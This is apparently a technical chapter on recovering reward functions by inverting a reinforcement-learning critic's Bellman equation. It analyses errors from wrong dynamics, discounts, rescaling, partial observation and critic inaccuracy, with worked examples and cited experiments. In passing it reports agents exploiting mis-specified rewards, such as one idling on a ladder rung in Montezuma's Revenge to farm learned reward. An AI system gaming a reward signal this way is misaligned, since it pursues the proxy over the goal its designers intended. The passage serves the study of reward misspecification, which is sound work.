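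Rewards are easier to recover if the agent makes soft-optimal choices based on its estimated rewards and those estimates converge to the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that, in a setting with only one state, an observer can then recover the rewards from action frequencies and the sum of the rewards. If the sum is unknown, a critic's average reward can set the overall level of the rewards instead, as it did for soft-optimal agents in the previous section.

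*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) finds that people who are still learning can be more informative than people with fixed behaviour, because changes in their behaviour distinguish between rewards that would lead to the same fixed behaviour. In most of its tests, modelling the person as learning was enough, even with the wrong parameters for the learning algorithm. The gradient example was more sensitive to wrong parameters, since a wrong step size reversed the sign of the inferred difference.

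## Wrong dynamics or a wrong discount

Even with the right policy, the inversion can fail because of the other two inputs, the dynamics and the discount. Let P be the true transition matrix of the critic's policy and γ the true discount, and suppose we use P′ and γ′ instead. With an exact critic V, we compute V − γ′P′V when we should compute V − γPV. The spurious reward is

- γ(P − P′)V if only the dynamics are wrong
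- (γ − γ′)PV if only the discount is wrong

If both are wrong, the total is γ(P − P′)V + (γ − γ′)P′V, so the two errors can add up or partly cancel.

### Errors in the transition model

Suppose our model of the key-and-door environment wrongly predicts that the agent reaches Door from Key only 90% of the time and that the run ends otherwise. The expected next value at Key is then 9 instead of 10, and the inversion returns a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, although the true reward for walking to the door is 0. The difference is part of the door's reward that we failed to subtract, and it makes Key look rewarding in itself. The other states are unaffected because the model is right about where they lead.

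The size of the error depends on where the model puts the missing 10% of probability. If the model kept the agent at Key instead of ending the run, the expected next value would be 9.9 and the spurious reward only 0.09. Moving probability between states of equal value causes no error. The total variation bound from the previous section still applies, with the model's next-state distribution in place of the wrong policy's. If the model makes the expected next value too high, it produces a spurious penalty at the current state.

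Something similar happens when we infer rewards from behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulates demonstrators in grid worlds who hold false beliefs about how their moves work, while the inference method assumes their beliefs are correct. The error in the inferred reward tracks the difference between the assumed and actual policies more closely than the error in the dynamics, so a false belief that barely changes the demonstrator's choices adds little error to the inferred reward. For a critic, the counterpart of this policy difference is how much the wrong dynamics change the expected next value.

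### Errors in the discount

A wrong discount affects every state with a nonzero expected next value.

| State | Expected next value | Reward with γ′ = 0.8 | Reward with γ′ = 0.9 (correct) | Reward with γ′ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Key | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Door | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount of 0.8, we subtract too little of the later reward, so states that only lead to the door appear to have rewards of their own. With 0.99, we subtract too much, so the same states appear to be penalised.

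In long tasks, a small error in the discount can cause a large error in the recovered reward. If an agent earns 1 at every step forever and the true discount is 0.99, every state has a value of 100. Inverting with 0.98 gives 100 − 98 = 2, twice the true reward, and inverting with 0.995 gives 0.5. If γ is the true discount and γ′ is the one used for inversion, the recovered reward is off by a factor of (1 − γ′)/(1 − γ), so the relative error in 1 − γ matters more than the error in γ.

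Still, with a critic, the size of the spurious reward is at most |γ − γ′| times the largest absolute value. Behaviour alone gives no such bound. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if potential shaping doesn't change the behaviour a model predicts, then assuming the wrong discount can produce a reward with different optimal policies. This is because the shaping terms cancel over a run only at the discount used to construct them. Similarly, if redistributing reward over next states doesn't change the predicted behaviour, then assuming the wrong dynamics can produce a reward with different optimal policies. The paper notes that these results use a strict standard, under which the optimal policies must be exactly the same, and that small errors would presumably give similar policies.

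### Finding the error with known rewards

If we know the reward at a state, we can solve the Bellman equation there for the discount:

γ = (V(s) − r_π(s)) / (expected next value at s)

Knowing that Key's reward is 0, we get 9/10 = 0.9. Start gives the same answer, 4.05/4.5 = 0.9.

Two known rewards can also reveal a wrong model. With the model in which the agent reaches the door 90% of the time, Key implies a discount of 9/9 = 1, while Start still implies 0.9. The task has only one discount, so something other than the discount must be wrong. Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence that the model is right, because errors in the model could shift both by the same amount.

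### Rewards mixed with values

The discount error has another form that makes its effect easier to see. The Bellman equation gives PV = (V − r_π)/γ. Substituting this into V − γ′PV gives

r̂ = (γ′/γ) r_π + (1 − γ′/γ) V

If γ′ is too low, the recovered reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value. With γ′ = 0.8 instead of the true 0.9, the weight on the value is 1/9, so Key gets 9/9 = 1. At γ′ = 0, the recovered reward equals the critic's value.

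Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when an agent optimises such a mixture. In their terms, a function r̂ conflates reward and value if, for some c > 0, some constant k and some β between 0 (exclusive) and 1,

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV*

The number β is the degree of conflation. The constants c and k are there because rescaling the reward or adding the same amount everywhere doesn't change which policies have the highest average reward.

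Their example has three states:

- a common state with a reward of 0, which the agent leaves with only a small probability ε per step, even when it tries to
- an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on
- a terminal goal with a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state

The best policy always moves on. It earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, which is about 1.12 when M = 20 and ε = 1/15. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal and earns −1 per step.

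Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the policy that maximises r̂ is the worst one if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof uses the sufficient conditions ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which at β = 1/9 are ε < 0.037 and M > 729. The instrumental goal has a high value because M comes next, so even a small share of that value outweighs its penalty of 1. An agent that stays there collects this share at every step, while one that moves on must wait a long time in the common state before it can collect M again.

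The example illustrates the danger of a mixture of the same form, but the theorem doesn't prove that inverting with a wrong discount has this effect. The theorem's V* is the optimal relative value function for average reward, while a critic here estimates the discounted values of whatever policy it was trained on.

The key-and-door example can show the danger in a discounted task if the agent could also wait at Key for a reward of 0. Inverting the critic with a discount of 0.8 and treating the result as a reward for being in each state would give waiting a reward of 1 per step. An agent trained on those rewards with a discount of 0.95 would value waiting forever at 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 and going to the door at 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5, so it would never open the door. At a discount of 0.9 the two options tie, and at 0.8 going to the door is better, 9 against 5. Testing the recovered reward only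 at the discount used in the inversion would therefore miss the problem.

Reward learning can produce the same mixture without any critic. Marklund and colleagues consider people who compare pairs of single steps and factor in the value they expect afterwards, while the learning method assumes they judge only immediate reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the method learns the value function plus a constant. They also describe an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent could collect the reward for finishing only once but could keep collecting the learned reward for being on the ladder.

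### One critic, many environments

If the dynamics are unknown, the inversion has no unique answer. For any transition matrix P′, the reward V − γP′V makes the critic exact. At Key, for instance, the entry of 9 is consistent with all of these:

| Where Key leads | Reward at Key |
|---|---|
| Door | 0 |
| Key itself | 0.9 |
| Start | 5.36 |
| End | 9 |

We can get any reward from 0 to 9 by mixing next states. The range is equally wide at the other states, since the expected next value can be anything from 0 to 10. Start's reward could be anywhere from −4.95 to 4.05, and Door's from 1 to 10. We can still tell from the critic that Door's reward is positive. No state has a higher value than Door, so Door's own reward must be at least (1 − γ) × 10 = 1.

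Recorded transitions can resolve the ambiguity because they show where the agent went. The corresponding problem for behaviour is that an agent's choices depend on both the rewards and the dynamics. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) fit both together using gradient methods, so the demonstrator's choices also provide evidence about the dynamics. In a synthetic environment and a transfer task, this improved both estimates and made better use of limited data.

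### Dynamics from values and known rewards

If the rewards are known, we can reverse the problem and solve for the dynamics. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, does this for environments in which each action has one possible outcome. If action a leads from s to s′, then

V(s′) = (Q(s,a) − r(s,a)) / γ

For "fetch" at Start, this gives (7.1 + 1)/0.9 = 9, and Key is the only state with a value of 9. For "leave", it gives (1 − 1)/0.9 = 0, which matches the value of End.

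This works only if all states have different values. Adamczyk shows that if every two states' values differ by more than δ, the method finds every next state as long as the values are accurate to within δ/(2/γ + 2). The smallest gap in the key-and-door example is 1, between Key and Door, so the method still works with errors up to about 0.23. In a small test with exact values, it identified every next state. Where several states share a value, Adamczyk suggests using critics for other policies or rewards and keeping only the candidates that fit all of them.

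Random outcomes make the problem harder. An expected next value of 9 could mean that "fetch" always leads to Key, or that it leads to Door 90% of the time and to End otherwise. Letcher and colleagues resolve this by using agents trained on several goals, each with a known reward function. Their method, P-learning, starts with a guessed model of the environment. It draws next states from the model, checks how far the agent's action values are from satisfying the Bellman equation for each goal, and adjusts the model to reduce the gap. Minimising the squared gap requires the double sampling described earlier, but both samples come from the model, so drawing them takes almost no compute.

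For finite environments and almost every choice of reward functions, Letcher and colleagues prove that the following numbers of goals are enough, given exact action values:

| Possible outcomes of each action | Goals |
|---|---|
| One, not known in advance | 1 |
| At most N, known in advance | N − 1 |
| At most N, not known in advance | 2N − 1 |
| Any number | as many as there are states |

More policies or discounts can't generally replace goals. Suppose one action leads with equal probability to one of three states that the agent can never leave, which give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step, while another action always leads to the middle state. The two actions have the same value under every policy and every discount, but their values differ under a goal that rewards only the middle state.

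In practice, fewer goals were often enough. Letcher and colleagues tested this in a grid world of four rooms with 68 cells. When moves were deterministic, one goal gave the exact dynamics. With wind that pushed the agent off course half the time, policies trained inside a model extracted from four goals came within about 1% of the best return on new goals. In a version with random teleportation, 20 goals brought the policies within about 0.1% of the best return, although the theorem requires 68.

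They also tested Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, using four fingertip-position goals. The agent's action values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted dynamics was only 0.00012. Policies trained inside the extracted model did nearly as well as optimal ones on new goals, including one that required particular joint speeds. The model's network predicts a small change from the current state, which may have helped by favouring nearby next states. Across 42 network sizes, agents with higher returns almost always gave more accurate dynamics, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

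One could use these dynamics to invert another critic whose reward is unknown, if both agents were trained in the same environment. But the extraction provides no test of whether the dynamics are correct. With enough goals, almost any set of action values gives a unique best-fitting model, even if the values are far from correct, just as any list of state values gives a reward.

### Rescaled and clipped numbers

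The inversion assumes that the critic outputs a value in the same units as the reward. Many training systems change those units, so an investigator has to undo the change first.

Multiplying all the values by a constant is harmless, because it multiplies the recovered rewards by the same constant, but adding a constant to them distorts the rewards. Suppose the network outputs (V − 5)/2, a common kind of normalisation. Its outputs are −0.475 at Start, 2 at Key and 2.5 at Door. Inverting these directly, with 0 for the terminal state, gives −1.375, −0.25 and 2.5. Doubling the results to restore the scale gives −2.75, −0.5 and 5 instead of 0, 0 and 10. The errors differ because the shift partly cancels where the run continues but not where it ends. Multiplying the network's outputs by 2 and adding 5 before the inversion gives the right answer. If the normalisation changes during training, the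 constants must come from the same point in training as the critic.

Nonlinear outputs require the same care. The networks of Letcher and colleagues end with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. In their tasks with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the sigmoid's output is the value. Someone who read out the sigmoid's input instead would have to apply the sigmoid before inverting the Bellman equation.

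The inversion can't recover the original value of a reward that was clipped during training. If training limits every reward to between −1 and 1, opening the door counts as 1, and the exact critic has values of 0.405, 0.9 and 1. The inversion correctly returns 0, 0 and 1, the rewards used in training, but the original reward for the door could have been 1, 10 or 1,000.

### Critics with partial observations

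A critic's input may omit part of the state. Suppose it omits whether the agent has the key, so that Start and Key look like the same room. Two-thirds of visits to the room are at Start and one-third are at Key. A critic trained on complete returns learns the weighted average of the two states' values, (2/3) × 4.05 + (1/3) × 9 = 5.7.

After the agent sees the room, its next observation is the room again, the door or the end of the run, each with probability 1/3. The inversion gives 5.7 − 0.9 × (5.7 + 10 + 0)/3 = 0.99, although the average reward in the room is 0. When the agent sees the room twice in a row, it must have picked up the key, so the second visit is worth 9. The critic values it at only 5.7 because both visits give it the same observation, so the inversion subtracts too little.

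A one-step temporal-difference critic trained on the same data would converge to 4.29, the value that satisfies the Bellman equation for these observations. Inverting the equation with this value gives the correct average reward of 0, even though 4.29 is not the expected return from the room. But neither critic can separate the reward at Start from the reward at Key.

A critic that conditions on the agent's full history of observations and actions avoids the problem, because we can treat that history as the state. We then have to evaluate the critic on the history extended by each possible next observation, and the dynamics must give the probability of each observation given the history.

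## How critic error passes into the recovered reward

Even with the right policy, dynamics and discount, the recovered reward can be wrong, because a critic is only an estimate. Write the critic as the true values plus a value error, V̂ = V^π + e. The inversion acts on the two parts separately:

r̂ = (V^π − γP_πV^π) + (e − γP_πe)

The first bracket is the true expected reward, so the spurious reward is

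r̂ − r_π = e − γP_πe

At each state, this is the critic's error there minus the discounted error expected at the next state.

Suppose the critic gives Key a value of 9.9 instead of 9 and is exact elsewhere.

| State | Critic | Value error | Recovered reward | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.05 | 0 | 4.05 − 0.45 × 9.9 = −0.405 | 0 |
| Key | 9.9 | 0.9 | 9.9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.9 | 0 |
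| Door | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One wrong entry in the critic distorts two recovered rewards. Key appears to give a reward of its own, and Start, which leads to Key half the time, appears to give a penalty.

Temporal-difference training would usually pass the error back to Start. If Key's entry stayed at 9.9, the updates would move Start's entry towards 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 9.9) + 0.5 × 1 = 4.455. The inversion would then return 4.455 − 0.45 × 9.9 = 0 at Start. The critic would have two wrong values instead of one, but the recovered reward would be wrong only at Key.

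The spurious reward r̂ − r_π is the critic's Bellman error, which is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation when we put the critic into it, V̂ − (r_π + γP_πV̂). The two are equal because V̂ − γP_πV̂ is the recovered reward r̂. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) derives the same relation between Bellman error and value error for action values, and argues, with experiments, that a small Bellman error is poor evidence of accurate values. But recovering rewards depends on the Bellman error, so a critic with inaccurate values can still give accurate rewards.

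### How large the reward error can be

Let m be the size of the largest value error. The error expected at the next state is an average of value errors, so its size is at most m, and at most γm after discounting. No spurious reward can therefore exceed m + γm. At the state where the value error has size m, subtracting something no larger than γm leaves at least m − γm. Hence

(1 − γ) max|e| ≤ max|r̂ − r_π| ≤ (1 + γ) max|e|

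*A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits the left-hand inequality to Williams and Baird (1993), who used it to bound the value error by the Bellman error. Fujimoto and colleagues give both inequalities and show that, in every environment, a critic with the same error in every state reaches the left-hand limit.

That critic would also have to be wrong at terminal states, where the inversion uses a value of 0. In the key-and-door example, fixing End at 0 raises the lower limit above 1 − γ = 0.1. If no spurious reward exceeds 1 in size, the value error is at most 1 at Door, 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 at Key and 1 + 0.45 × 1.9 = 1.855 at Start. The largest spurious reward is therefore at least 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53 times the largest value error.

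In absolute terms, the inversion never quite doubles the largest error. The relative error can grow much more, because values can be much larger than rewards. If no reward exceeds R in size, values can reach R/(1 − γ). A value error that is a fraction p of this maximum can produce a reward error of

(1 + γ) × pR/(1 − γ)

which is p(1 + γ)/(1 − γ) as a fraction of R. The factor (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99.

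Suppose an agent alternates forever between two rooms and earns a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, both rooms have a value of 100. If the critic's estimate for each room is off by 1%, or 1 unit of value, the error in the recovered reward depends on whether the two errors have the same sign.

| Critic in room A | Critic in room B | Recovered reward in A | Recovered reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|
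| 101 | 101 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 101 | 99 | 2.99 | −0.99 |

In the first row, the rewards are 1% too high. In the second, they are off by 199%, and room B appears to carry a penalty. To guarantee rewards within 10% here, we would need values accurate to about 0.05%.

The factor of 199 applies only when a value is the sum of many rewards. In the key-and-door example, the only large reward comes at the end of the run, so the largest value equals the largest reward, which is 10. A 1% error in that value is 0.1, so the spurious reward is at most 0.19, or 1.9% of the reward at Door. This could still mislead someone reading the recovered reward at Key, where the true reward is 0 and any error looks like a reward.

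### Broad errors and local errors

The two rows of the table are the extreme cases. When all states have the same error c, the recovered reward's error is c − γc = (1 − γ)c. When the error changes sign at every step, a state with error c is followed by one with error −c, so the recovered reward's error is c − γ(−c) = (1 + γ)c.

Most errors fall between these extremes. If the errors at different states are independent, with a typical size of σ, and each state has one successor, the typical spurious reward is σ√(1 + γ²), or about 1.4σ when γ is close to 1. With k equally likely successors, the successors' errors partly average out and the typical size falls to σ√(1 + γ²/k), which stays above σ because the error at the state itself remains.

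A comparison by Fujimoto and colleagues shows that the size of a critic's value error is, by itself, a poor guide to the error in the recovered rewards. At γ = 0.99, a critic that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 1 in every state. A critic that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1. The rewards recovered from the two critics are therefore about equally accurate, even though the first critic's value error is a hundred times larger.

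Eigenvectors describe the cases in between. An eigenvector of P_π is a pattern of errors that the matrix only rescales, so that P_πe = λe for some number λ, the eigenvalue. For such a pattern,

e − γP_πe = (1 − γλ)e

A constant error has λ = 1, and an error that alternates in sign from one step to the next has λ = −1. With λ = 0, the errors at the possible next states average to zero, so the reward error equals the value error.

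Suppose an agent on a ring of states steps left or right with equal probability, and the critic's error forms a sine wave around the ring. The average error at a state's two neighbours is cos(2π/L) times the error at that state, where L is the wavelength in states, so λ = cos(2π/L). If the agent always steps in the same direction, the error at the next state is the same wave shifted by one state. λ is then complex, and inverting the Bellman equation multiplies the typical size of the error by √(1 + γ² − 2γ cos(2π/L)). At γ = 0.99, the factors are as follows.

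| Wavelength in states | Factor for random steps | Factor for steps in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Any error on the ring is a sum of such waves. The inversion nearly removes the broad waves and enlarges the shortest ones. When steps go in only one direction, more of the error passes into the recovered reward, because the change in error from one state to the next no longer cancels against the change on the other side.

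Eigenvectors are less useful for the key-and-door example, where no run returns to a state it has left. Computing e − γP_πe directly is easier there.

### Shorter time steps

Robots and simulated bodies move continuously, so the designer chooses the number of time steps per second. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) gives the scaling that keeps the task the same when that number changes. With a step of δt seconds, the reward per step is r·δt and the discount per step is γ^δt, where r is the reward per second and γ the discount per second. As δt gets smaller, the values hardly change, but the reward recovered from the difference between successive values shrinks with δt.

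We divide the recovered reward by δt to express it per second, which also divides the spurious reward by δt. Suppose the true reward is 1 per second and the discount is 0.99 per second, so values are about 100 at any step length. The table shows the effect of a value error of 1.

| Steps per second | True reward per step | Error per second, same error everywhere | Error per second, alternating error |
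|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 200 |

Real errors are unlikely to alternate perfectly at 100 steps per second, because successive states are nearly identical and a network tends to make similar errors on similar inputs. If the error changes smoothly along the agent's path, its change per step shrinks in proportion to δt, and the error per second levels off. Errors that don't shrink with the step, such as those from sensor noise in the critic's input or from rounding, still grow when measured per second. For example, in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, neighbouring numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart, so a critic that outputs values near 100 in this format can't register a reward of 0.01 per step.

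Tallec and colleagues study how the same problem affects the choice of actions. They prove that the difference between an action value and the state value shrinks in proportion to the time step δt, so an approximation error much larger than this difference is likely to corrupt the ranking of actions. In their experiments, two standard methods that learn action values broke down at short time steps.

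In the limit of very short steps with deterministic motion, their version of the Bellman equation rearranges to

r = −(ln γ)V − dV/dt

where dV/dt is the rate at which the value changes along the agent's path. Recovering the reward then requires the slope of the critic, and a critic can have accurate heights but inaccurate slopes.

Random dynamics also make the reward hard to recover, even with a perfect critic. If the value fluctuates randomly by about 1 over a second, it fluctuates by about √δt over a step of δt seconds, while the reward per step is only δt. To estimate a reward of 1 per second to within 10%, we need about 100 sampled next states at each state with one step per second, and about 10,000 with 100 steps per second. Squaring the samples makes the problem worse. Jia and Zhou (2021) show in *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space* that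 the mean-square temporal-difference error approximates the quadratic variation, which is the accumulated squares of the random fluctuations. They conclude that this error is an unsuitable objective for estimating values.

### Why the critic cannot expose its own errors

With Key's value at 9.9, the inversion returns rewards of −0.405, 0.9 and 10. As with the half-trained critic earlier, the faulty values would be exactly right in an environment with these rewards, so the error can't be detected from the critic alone.

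A designer can deliberately produce the same pattern of a reward next to a penalty through potential shaping. The spurious reward e − γP_πe has the form of potential shaping with Φ = −e, averaged over next states. We therefore can't distinguish a critic that overestimates Key by 0.9 from an exact critic of a task shaped with a potential of −0.9 at Key.

This resemblance doesn't make the errors harmless. Shaping preserves the best policies when the agent receives it on each transition, but the inversion returns an average for each state. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policies in some environment. If we give both actions at Start the recovered −0.405, fetching the key appears better than leaving by 0.9 × 9.9 = 8.91. With the true averages, the difference would be 8.1. Shaping on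 each transition would have applied the penalty only to fetching and left the difference at 8.1.

A known reward can reveal an error without showing which value is wrong. If we know that walking from Key to Door gives 0, the recovered 0.9 must be spurious, but either Key's value should be 9 or Door's should be 11. Recovering the correct reward at some states also doesn't show that the critic's values are correct. A critic with values of 4.455, 9.9 and 11 gives rewards of 0, 0 and 11. It passes a check at Start and Key although all three values are wrong, because the whole spurious reward is at Door. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that if the data lack a state-action pair that the policy can reach, a critic can satisfy the Bellman equation on all the recorded pairs and still have wrong values there.

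### Adding up rewards along a path

Errors between neighbouring states cancel when we ask for the reward over several steps instead of one. Along a deterministic path, the discounted spurious rewards cancel in the same way as the terms of potential shaping. After n steps, their sum is

e₀ − γⁿe_n

where e₀ is the value error at the first state and e_n the error at the state reached after n steps. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) uses the same telescoping sum to combine temporal-difference errors into estimates of how good an action was.

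In the task where the reward is 1 per step, values are 100 and value errors are at most 1, sums of the recovered reward are much more reliable over longer runs of steps.

| Steps added up | True discounted sum | Largest possible error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.99 | 199% |
| 5 | 4.9 | 1.95 | 40% |
| 20 | 18.2 | 1.82 | 10% |
| 100 | 63.4 | 1.37 | 2% |

Summing the recovered rewards reduces the error but loses resolution. A sum over 20 steps shows how much reward the agent earned on that stretch, but not at which steps. The sum over the whole run is just the critic's value at the first state, with its original 1% error. Summing also removes the extra error caused by short time steps. At 100 steps per second, a sum over one second has an error of at most about 2, the same as with a single one-second step.

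The critic's errors at the two ends of a run don't cancel. If the critic values Key at 9.9, the recovered rewards from Key to the end of the run sum to 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9, which is 0.9 too high. The expected sum from Start is −0.405 + 0.5 × (0.81 + 8.1) = 4.05, which is correct because Key is now in the middle of the run, so its error cancels.

When the policy or the dynamics are random, the cancellation holds for the average over the policy's paths. Using single samples, V̂(s) − γV̂(s′), would make it hold for each path, but the sum would then not depend on what happened along the way. With an exact critic, the sum is −4.05 + 0 + 8.1 = 4.05 for a run that fetches the key and also 4.05 for a run that leaves, although the actual returns are 7.1 and 1, respectively.

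### Fitting a sparse reward

A second remedy is to assume that the designer rewarded only a few states, as is the case in many tasks. We could then look for a reward that is zero almost everywhere and still roughly fits the critic.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, simplify learned reward functions by searching over potentials Φ for the shaped reward with the smallest mean absolute value, which favours rewards with many zeros. In a ten-by-ten grid with one rewarded goal, they added shaping that hid the goal, and the search recovered a reward close to the original.

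Applied directly to r̂, the method would fail. Choosing Φ = V̂ cancels the recovered reward in every state, so the sparsest answer is always that the designer rewards nothing. We have to penalise departures from the critic as well, for example by choosing the reward r that minimises

½ Σ_s (V̂(s) − V_r(s))² + μ Σ_s |r(s)|

where V_r is the exact value function for r, and μ sets how strongly we prefer zeros. For the critic with Key at 9.9, a weight of μ = 1.1 gives rewards of 0 at Start, 0 at Key and 9.85 at Door. Both spurious rewards disappear, and Door's reward is slightly too small because the penalty shrinks whatever it doesn't remove.

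The same fit removes real rewards. If the true reward for walking to the door were −0.5, an exact critic would have values of 3.825, 8.5 and 10, and plain inversion would correctly return −0.5 at Key. The sparse fit returns 0 at Key and 9.17 at Door. With this weight, it would return 0 for any real penalty at Key up to about 2.8 and lower Door's reward to compensate.

Small rewards that recur at every step are easier to keep, provided that we fit the values instead of deleting small entries of r̂. At γ = 0.99, a real cost of 0.05 per step lowers every value by 5. Value errors that alternate between +0.025 and −0.025 produce recovered rewards of about ±0.05. A cut-off on the rewards treats the two alike, but their effects on the values differ by a factor of 199. On a ring where the agent always steps in one direction, a fit with μ = 1 would reduce the cost only from 0.05 to 0.0499. The same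 fit would remove the alternating errors completely if they occurred alone.

If both occur together, the recovered rewards alternate between 0 and −0.1, and the sparse fit leaves them almost unchanged. Their average absolute value is 0.05, the same as for a constant reward of −0.05, so smoothing them wouldn't lower the penalty. For such cases, Jenner and Gleave offer an alternative that penalises differences between the rewards of successive steps. It would favour the constant reward, but it would also blur a reward that really occurs at a single state.

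Jenner and Gleave's method worked less well on rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations, which were still noisy afterwards. They infer that this noise isn't potential shaping, so no choice of Φ can remove it. A critic's errors do have the form of potential shaping, averaged over next states, so they are a better target for a search over Φ. However, Jenner and Gleave tested reward models, not rewards recovered from critics.

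An earlier method, from *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, applies the sparsity assumption while learning the values. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014) train a function to score an expert's actions above the alternatives and treat the scores as optimal action values. They compute the reward implied by these scores, using what they call the inverse Bellman equation, and penalise its absolute size. Because the penalty shapes the scores during training, it can't be added to a finished critic without refitting the values.

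They compute the penalty from single observed next states, which they note is stricter than penalizing the expected reward. Absolute values cause the same problem as squares did earlier: at Start, the sampled rewards average 4.05 in absolute value, although the expected reward is 0. A fit to a critic should therefore average over next states before taking absolute values.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* uses a squared penalty on the implied reward instead. The penalty selects an offset for each state, which the expert's actions leave undetermined. It tends to spread rewards out rather than make them sparse, because one reward of 10 adds 100 to the penalty, while two rewards of 5 add only 50 in total. The method then clips extreme rewards before fitting a network to them. Across six simulated tasks, the recovered rewards had an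 average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, and a rank correlation of 0.85. These measures ignore errors in the scale and overall level of the rewards. The values also came from demonstrations, so the results don't show how well a squared penalty would work on a critic trained from rewards.

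## What measurements of trained critics imply

The bounds in the previous section allow an accurate critic to give poor rewards and an inaccurate critic to give good ones. Fujimoto and colleagues found both cases in trained networks. They measured value errors alongside Bellman errors. Because the Bellman error equals the spurious reward, their results also show how accurate the recovered rewards would be.

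### Value errors and reward errors in simulated robots

The experiments used five simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot's policy was trained for 3 million steps with TD3, an actor-critic method, and always chose the same action in a given state. The policy itself generated one dataset of a million transitions, and increasingly noisy versions of it generated five more. At a noise level of 0.5, the robot took a completely random action half the time and otherwise took the policy's action plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

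Fujimoto and colleagues trained action-value networks in three ways:

- Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) shrinks the squared gap between Q(s,a) and r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the policy's action at s′. It adjusts both action values.
- Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) uses the same gap but treats the next value as a fixed target, as temporal-difference learning does.
- Monte Carlo training fits the returns that followed each action.

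Each true value came from resetting the simulator to the tested state and action and running the policy for 1,000 steps. Because nothing was random, one run was enough, and the squared Bellman errors needed no double sampling.

The table shows results for networks trained and tested on the policy's own data. The value error is the average absolute error as a share of the average true value. The reward error is the square root of the mean squared Bellman error. For scale, the second column gives an estimate of the typical reward per step, which is the average true value times 1 − γ (0.01).

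| Task | Typical reward | BRM value error | BRM reward error | FQE value error | FQE reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13.8 | 3% | 1.0 | 3% | 6.2 |
| Hopper | 3.9 | 8% | 0.4 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Walker2d | 5.3 | under 1% | under 0.1 | under 1% | 0.2 |
| Ant | 5.8 | 16% | 1.6 | 11% | 6.2 |
| Humanoid | 5.7 | 6% | 1.1 | 2% | 6.8 |

On HalfCheetah, FQE's values were off by only 3%, but its mean squared Bellman error was 38.96. The square root of that is about 6.2 per step, or 45% of the typical reward. On Humanoid, the reward error was larger than the typical reward, even though the values were off by 2%. A few very large errors could account for much of this, because squaring gives them more weight.

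These errors would have been far larger if the value errors at successive states had been independent. A 3% value error on HalfCheetah is about 41 units, and independent errors of that size would give reward errors of almost 60. Most of the value error therefore cancelled, but the remainder was still large relative to the rewards, because values are about 100 times larger than rewards at this discount.

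BRM did better on HalfCheetah because, in a deterministic task, its loss is the squared difference between the recovered reward, Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′), and the observed reward. Minimising this loss trains the network to give the right rewards when inverted, and affects the accuracy of the values only indirectly.

This is clearer on the noisy datasets, where FQE had more accurate values than BRM but a larger Bellman error in all 25 cases. On HalfCheetah with a noise level of 0.5, BRM's values were off by 50%, or about 690 units, but its mean squared Bellman error was only 0.09. The recovered rewards would be off by about 0.3 per step, or 2% of the typical reward. FQE halved the value error to 25%, but its reward error was 12.

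A network trained with BRM may give accurate rewards on data like its noisy training set but worse ones on states that the policy itself visits. When Fujimoto and colleagues tested networks from all the datasets on those states, BRM networks with larger value errors also had larger Bellman errors, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.99.

In a further experiment, they trained on a single run of 1,000 steps, so that no relevant transition was missing. The table gives average absolute errors for two of the tasks.

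| Training method | HalfCheetah value error | HalfCheetah reward error | Humanoid value error | Humanoid reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRM | 23.39 | 0.41 | 4.50 | 0.12 |
| FQE | 8.89 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.75 | 2.76 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

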